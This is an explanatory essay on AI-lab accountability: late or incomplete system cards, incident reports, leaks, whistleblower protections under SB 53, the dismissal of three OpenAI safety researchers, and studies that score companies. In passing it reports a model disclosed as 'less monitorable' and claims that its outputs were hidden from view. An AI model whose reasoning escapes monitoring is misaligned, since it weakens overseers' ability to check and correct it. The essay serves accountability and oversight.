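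## How staff and the public learn whether the process was followed

Customers can't see a launch review, so if a company skips a promised test, the launch looks to them like any other. Only employees are likely to know before the launch. Outsiders may find out later from the company's own documents, an accident, a court case or an employee who talks.

### System cards and change logs

A system card is usually the first evidence outsiders get, and it can contain facts that embarrass the company. OpenAI disclosed at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model was "less monitorable". Within a week, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited that disclosure as a reason for mandatory independent audits. The Midas Project was also able to make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone could use published documents to compare the model's rating with OpenAI's rule for models with that rating.

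But the company decides what goes into the card. Cards rarely mention how many days the testers had, what the company's safety advisers recommended or whether an executive overruled them, so every sentence in a card can be accurate even if the company skipped a step.

Some cards also arrive late or not at all, as several did in 2025.

| Model | Release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
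| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | It had finished safety testing before the first release |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April | The first version was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | No detailed explanation, though an adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

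Google's explanation is weak, since anyone could use the "experimental" model for free within days. OpenAI's is better, because OpenAI already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. But it means OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, and therefore which test results the public sees.

SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by release day, so a three-week delay could lead to a fine. A card can still be incomplete on launch day. OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card six days after launch, so the first customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read that warning.

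Change logs help outsiders notice when a company weakens a rule, but they don't record a new interpretation of an old one. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex rested on such an interpretation, so even a perfect log would not have shown it. The defence also depended on the model being unable to work alone for long periods, although OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

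### Incident reports, leaks and testimony

Incident reports can reveal failures that a system card left out, but the company usually writes them. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), OpenAI pointed them to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Casar called this insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs his group had asked for. OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep raw records of a cyberattack off the internet, but it could have shown them to congressional staff in private.

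OpenAI's reply to dozens of members of Congress also left out the two employees who had warned executives about security months before the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawmakers raised this omission in October, citing The New York Times, which had learned of the warnings.

SB 53 keeps companies' individual incident reports to California confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. An outsider who reads about an accident may therefore never learn whether the company reported it on time.

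Leaks can be faster and less flattering to the company, but they are hard to check. In September 2026, reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited how much people could see of Astra's outputs to make the model more capable. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". Readers couldn't tell how much of the leak was true.

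Witnesses in court have to answer under oath, and the public learned through Zico Kolter's testimony of the two delays he had refused to discuss with a reporter. But Kolter testified only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. Testimony also tends to come late. In the spring of 2026, former directors described launches from 2022 and 2023. Late testimony can still be useful. A coalition of more than 50 groups asked California's attorney general to revisit OpenAI's restructuring because of evidence from the trial (Economic Security Project, 2026).

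### How staff can report a problem

An employee who notices a skipped step can report it inside the company. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, which is useful because a badly designed test can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Since April 2024, staff have also been able to report anonymously at any hour through OpenAI's Integrity Line.

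The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes an open letter that current and former OpenAI employees published in June 2024, asking AI companies to let staff take safety concerns to the public without fear of retaliation. OpenAI had recently faced criticism over exit agreements that restricted what departing employees could say about the company.

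OpenAI has since expanded its policy. In January 2026 AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it had reason to check what had changed.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy without going through the officer in charge of the policy. In October 2024, the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Its wider whistleblowing policy was still private when the company answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025). Drew describes OpenAI's later update to its whistleblower policy as following similar steps by Anthropic (*OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*).

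Internal reports miss whatever employees don't notice or don't think worth reporting, and the company usually decides whether the public hears about them. Anthropic did disclose its late tests from 2024, but those were fairly easy to admit. Staff also have to know that a reporting channel exists and trust it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

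### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects some of these employees, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

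Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This demanding standard gives managers a good reason to document their decisions.

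These provisions leave large gaps. They probably don't cover a product manager who notices a missing test, or any contractor, and the list of people an employee can tell doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Suppose a safety researcher learns that OpenAI released a model without sending the Safety Advisory Group the test results. That would break the Preparedness Framework, but it might not break SB 53, which holds OpenAI to its newer framework. If it didn't, the researcher would need reasonable grounds to believe that the release created a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to establish than a missing report.

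### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its own investigation.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons.

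Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the most detailed version of the company's suspicions. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about Astra's design. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages. It had some reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

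The researchers say they did not leak the article's contents or share confidential information outside the company. Each describes a different reason for dismissal. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that board members and senior executives knew Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

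Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department hadn't done so. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang admits opening the email. But no public evidence shows that any of them gave Greenblatt confidential designs. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, though the practice can look suspicious and may leave neither side able to prove what the messages contained. There is also no public proof that OpenAI wanted to punish the researchers for their safety work. The company said the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator but didn't identify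 them, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, but the agreement gave METR less access than Sam Altman had promised, so the fear had some basis.

Constantin reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. Specific answers would help a great deal. OpenAI could also let an independent lawyer examine the evidence in confidence, which would protect its secrets and the researchers' privacy.

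### Why the case matters for staff who see a problem

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, its other employees still don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong, so they can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. A researcher who needs to explain a failed test to METR might reasonably keep the conversation short or ask a lawyer to join. If the researchers' account is right, the lesson for staff is worse, because they could lose their jobs for doing safety work well.

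Suppose five employees notice a skipped test, and each would report it with probability 60%. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. If fear of dismissal lowers the probability to 10% each, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The real chance may be even lower, because the calculation assumes the five decide independently, when in practice they would all have heard about the same dismissals.

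A company must be able to dismiss people who leak designs, since a competitor or a hostile government could use them, but it also needs staff to talk frankly with outside evaluators. The researchers say that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, which would have made honest mistakes more likely. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. A short public rule on what staff may share, through which app and with whose approval would make it easier to punish real leaks and safer for staff to report problems.

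In August, after the Hugging Face attack but before the dismissals, a coalition of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

### Studies that score the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments made from 2023 onwards, based on public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

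A zero on that commitment means the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still protect its weights and have good reasons not to publish the details, which could help thieves. OpenAI's 83% could overstate what the company does, since a company can publish an excellent account of its process and then skip part of it.

Academics have given safety frameworks lower scores. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

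The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. The institute published another edition in summer 2026, so the December grades apply to older policies. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, though the outside experts do the grading.

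All these studies mainly grade what companies write. A company that promises ten steps and secretly skips three would probably score higher than one that promises four and takes all of them. The scores are useful for comparing promises and disclosure, but checking what happened before a launch requires internal records or witnesses, which is why outside checks of compliance are valuable.

### Eight questions to ask about a launch

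Good answers don't prove that a company followed its process, but a bad answer gives customers, journalists and regulators something specific to ask about.

1. Did the company publish the system card by the day people could first use the model, and has it changed the card since?
2. Does the card identify the version of the model behind each test result, including the results from outside testers?
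3. What capability level did the company assign to the model, and which safeguards did its framework require at that level on launch day?
4. Did the company change or reinterpret that requirement in the months before the launch? An archived copy of the framework will often answer this.
5. How long did outside testers have, what could they see, and could they publish without the company's consent?
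6. Does the company name the person or body that approved the launch, and does it disclose any advice against it?
7. Can staff read a clear policy on reporting safety concerns, and does it explain how they may talk to regulators and outside evaluators?
8. Has any later incident report, court testimony or official investigation contradicted what the company published at launch?
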